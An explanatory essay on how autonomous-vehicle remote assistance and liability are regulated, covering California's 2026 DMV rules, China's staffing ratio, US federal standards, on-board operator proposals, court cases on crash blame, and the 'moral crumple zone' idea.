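Waymo says that its agents cannot steer, brake or accelerate. But the final rule from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires every remote assistant to be able to bring the car to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there. This is a narrow override. It adds a safeguard, but California also lets assistants advise a car to go, so the risk that appeared in Austin, of an assistant sending a car past a school bus, remains. The rule does not require anyone to watch the car, so the agent will usually learn of a problem only when the car or a caller reports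 it. Stopping in the current path could also be dangerous on a freeway.

The law sets response deadlines mainly for emergencies. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) shows why with figures from San Francisco's power cut in December 2025. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to have vehicles moved, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. Since 1 July 2026, someone who knows the car's situation must answer first responders within 30 seconds. Local officials can declare an area off-limits during an emergency, and companies then have two minutes to order their cars out, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

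A company must tell the department how it chooses the number of assistants on duty, but the rules set no minimum. The 30-second limit may force companies to hire more people for the telephone line without shortening the queue of cars waiting for answers.

Remote drivers must have held a valid licence for three years, with a nearly clean record and no drink-driving conviction in the past ten years. Remote assistants need only a valid licence, and the department has confirmed that a foreign one is enough. The difference reflects the idea that advising a car is less dangerous than driving it. That idea looks less sensible after the incident on East Oltorf Street, where an assistant's wrong advice led a stationary car to drive past children boarding a bus.

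#### What happens to a company that breaks the rules?

California's police could not easily ticket a car with nobody in it. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" since 1 July 2026, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond. If the officer saw a clear danger of injury, the manufacturer must pass the notice to the department within 24 hours.

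The notice carries no set penalty. A human driver who collects enough tickets loses their licence, but according to the assembly's paper, it is unclear what the department would do about a company that collected notices. Koopman told ABC7 News, in *Driverless cars can now get citations*, that a fine of a few hundred dollars would matter little to a large company, but that keeping count of the notices might be enough to motivate it.

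The department's other new powers probably matter more. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, which it rarely did because the step was so drastic. It can now limit a fleet's size, hours or roads, and can order a company to put a test driver back in the car. The freeway ban of November 2026 was one such restriction, and it left Waymo's city service running. A regulator with these powers can also deal with an error that every car in the fleet shares, a kind of human correction that no driver or remote agent can provide.

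### China's ratio

China regulates the number of helpers directly. Its transport ministry's December 2023 guidelines require a safety officer on board most automated vehicles that carry paying passengers. If the city government consents, a fully automated taxi in a designated area may use a remote safety officer instead, but each officer may look after no more than three cars.

With about 3,000 cars on the road, Waymo would need 1,000 people on duty to meet the ratio of one person for every three cars. In February 2026 it had about 70. A company staffed at that ratio could cope much better with a power cut that made every car request help at once. But it would also pay many people who had nothing to do on a normal day, and Bainbridge's research suggests they would not stay alert.

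China has kept a person responsible for cars whose owners sit at the wheel. Users of its two approved Level 3 models have to take over when prompted. Shenzhen, which passed the country's first comprehensive local law on such cars in 2022, requires a driver in every car below full automation and holds that driver liable for accidents in which the car is at fault. If there is no driver, the owner or manager pays. Whoever pays can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash.

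### What does American federal law require?

In the United States, the federal government regulates how manufacturers build vehicles, while the states regulate drivers and decide who may operate on their roads. Federal law therefore has many rules about steering wheels but very few about remote helpers.

Many federal safety standards assumed that every car had a driver's seat with a steering wheel in front of it. In March 2022 NHTSA rewrote its crash-protection standards so that a car designed only for automated driving could meet them without manual controls. Such a car must still protect the people inside as well as an ordinary car does. Other standards still assumed a driver. The one on brakes, for instance, required a foot control.

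A manufacturer whose car cannot meet a standard can ask for an exemption, but the usual kind covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox first claimed that its car, which has no steering wheel or pedals, met the existing standards. NHTSA investigated and closed the matter in August 2025 by granting an exemption for demonstration rides. Zoox needed a further exemption to charge for rides. In September 2025, NHTSA announced plans to amend its standards on gear selectors, windscreens and lights for cars with no manual controls.

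Tesla's Cybercab is subject to the same standards. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles without waiting for the government to approve the design, so Tesla needs an exemption only if the Cybercab doesn't meet one of the standards.

These decisions all concern equipment, and none creates a duty to have a person available by radio. NHTSA is updating its guidance on automated driving, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that the agency opened a consultation on 31 July 2026 that may cover emergency responders. But the guidance is voluntary, and comments don't close until July 2027.

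Congress could go further with the proposed SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which would set federal safety standards for automated vehicles and strengthen NHTSA's authority while speeding up their use, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. Senator Markey, who could not find out through his inquiry how often remote staff help the cars, has announced a bill on remote assistance. Such a bill would be most useful if it required companies to report how often this happens. A limit on latency would be easier to write but would do less for safety, since most of the delay comes from the person.

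### Should the law put someone on board?

Some legislators want a person inside the vehicle, regardless of what remote staff can do. California nearly required this for lorries. In 2023 its legislature passed a bill, strongly backed by the Teamsters, that would have required a trained human operator in any autonomous vehicle weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that state agencies already had the authority they needed. He vetoed a similar bill in 2024.

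The department now allows heavy driverless lorries, under rules that it developed in the years after the first veto and that took effect in April 2026 (Mishra, 2026). A manufacturer must first complete 500,000 miles with a safety driver and then another 500,000 without one. For cars and other light vehicles, the figure is 50,000 miles at each stage.

These distances can show basic competence but prove little about safety. By the rule of three, a vehicle that drives 500,000 miles without an injury crash could still have a true rate as high as six per million miles, above the 3.77 that Waymo estimates for human drivers in its cities. After 50,000 miles without one, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 60 per million. The department also requires a safety case, so it does not rely on mileage alone, but supporters of an on-board operator can fairly say that the human leaves the cab well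 before anyone can measure the risk.

Boston city councillors proposed an ordinance in 2025 that would require a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle and a study of the technology's effects. At a hearing that October, union members spoke about safety and drivers' livelihoods. Waymo and advocates for blind people opposed the operator requirement. The advocates described taxi and ride-hailing drivers refusing to carry their guide dogs. The council did not vote on the proposal at that hearing.

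A blind passenger could still use a self-driving taxi with an operator on board, and the operator might help them find the door. But the operator's wages would remove much of the saving that could make the service cheap, and some operators might refuse blind passengers, as some drivers do. The disability argument against requiring an operator is therefore strong for taxis. It has little bearing on lorries with no passengers, where the dispute is about safety, cost and jobs.

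The safety argument for lorries is easy to understand, because they are heavy and take longer to stop. In a 2026 poll that the assembly's paper cites, 85 percent of Americans were concerned about driverless trucks, and 54 percent were very concerned. But 61 percent said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns about driverless vehicles, so people who are uneasy do not necessarily want someone in the cab.

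A law that only requires a person to be on board may also achieve very little. Soon after Aurora began driverless freight runs in Texas in 2025, the company that builds its lorries asked it to put a person back in the driver's seat. Aurora agreed, but said that the observer would not drive and that the lorry did not need one to operate safely. An on-board operator law could put thousands of such observers in lorries to little effect unless it also covered their duties, their breaks and what they may do with the controls.

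### Who answers when the car fails?

When supervised software makes a mistake, legal responsibility generally starts with the person in the driver's seat, who was supposed to be watching. Police and insurers treat a missed red light as the driver's mistake, even if the software drove through it. A driverless car has no such person, so its operator has to answer for what the system did. The same mistake by the same software can therefore be a car owner's responsibility in one case and a company's in the other.

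This gives companies a commercial reason to keep a human in the seat. A carmaker that sells a Level 2 system can leave most of the legal risk with its customers, while a robotaxi company has to bear that risk itself. California requires companies that deploy autonomous vehicles to show that they have insurance, a bond or enough money of their own to pay damages for the collisions their cars cause.

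British and German law reduce how much injured people must prove about fault. In Britain, a 2018 act requires the insurer to pay the victim when an automated car causes a crash while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. In Germany, the keeper of a vehicle is liable for the harm it causes, even without proof of carelessness, and must also insure the technical supervisor.

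Punishing a company is a separate matter from making it pay damages. A company cannot go to prison, and a large one can treat fines as a cost of business. But it can lose its permit, as Cruise did in 2023 after regulators said it had paused the video of its San Francisco collision before the part that showed the car dragging the pedestrian. Britain's act also allows individuals to be punished. It makes it an offence to give false safety information or withhold it, with a more serious offence if someone dies or is badly hurt, and senior managers can be held liable.

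### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that a human operator in an automated system may absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. The operator had only limited control over what happened, but was the easiest person to see. Her examples included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, after which public accounts focused more on the operators' errors than on how the machines had confused them.

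After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged only the test car's operator, although Uber had switched off the Volvo's emergency braking, delayed emergency braking by its own self-driving system and removed the second employee from the car. An Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in 2019. The next year a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

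However, she had considerable control over the outcome. She had working brakes and a steering wheel, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. She was also breaking a rule she knew. A conviction would have fitted Elish's description exactly if she had been watching the road and had failed to act only because she trusted the software to warn her, since its warning would have come too late.

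Her case fits the other half of the idea better. Uber had given her a task that people do badly and had rarely checked how she did it. Her guilt doesn't rule out Uber's, but the criminal case dealt only with hers.

A civil jury can divide the blame between the driver and the manufacturer. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found a driver 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. The man was driving a Tesla on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and reached down for it with his foot on the accelerator. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend. Tesla had argued that the driver alone was at fault.

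The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal. The driver had more control than Elish's operators did, since pressing the accelerator overrode the car's speed control, and the jury assigned him most of the fault. But it still held Tesla, which had sold him the system, partly responsible. The verdict does not bind other juries, and one might be more sympathetic to a driver who did less wrong. But carmakers can no longer assume they will escape liability by arguing that the driver was supposed to be watching.

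Remote assistants could be the next to be blamed. California requires companies to keep a list of every assistant by name, with the kinds of request each is certified to answer. Investigators can use the list to check whether an assistant was trained for the question they were given, but it also makes it easy to name the employee who pressed "No". Under Britain's scheme, the company holds the operator's licence, so it would still be responsible for the journey even if it dismissed an assistant.
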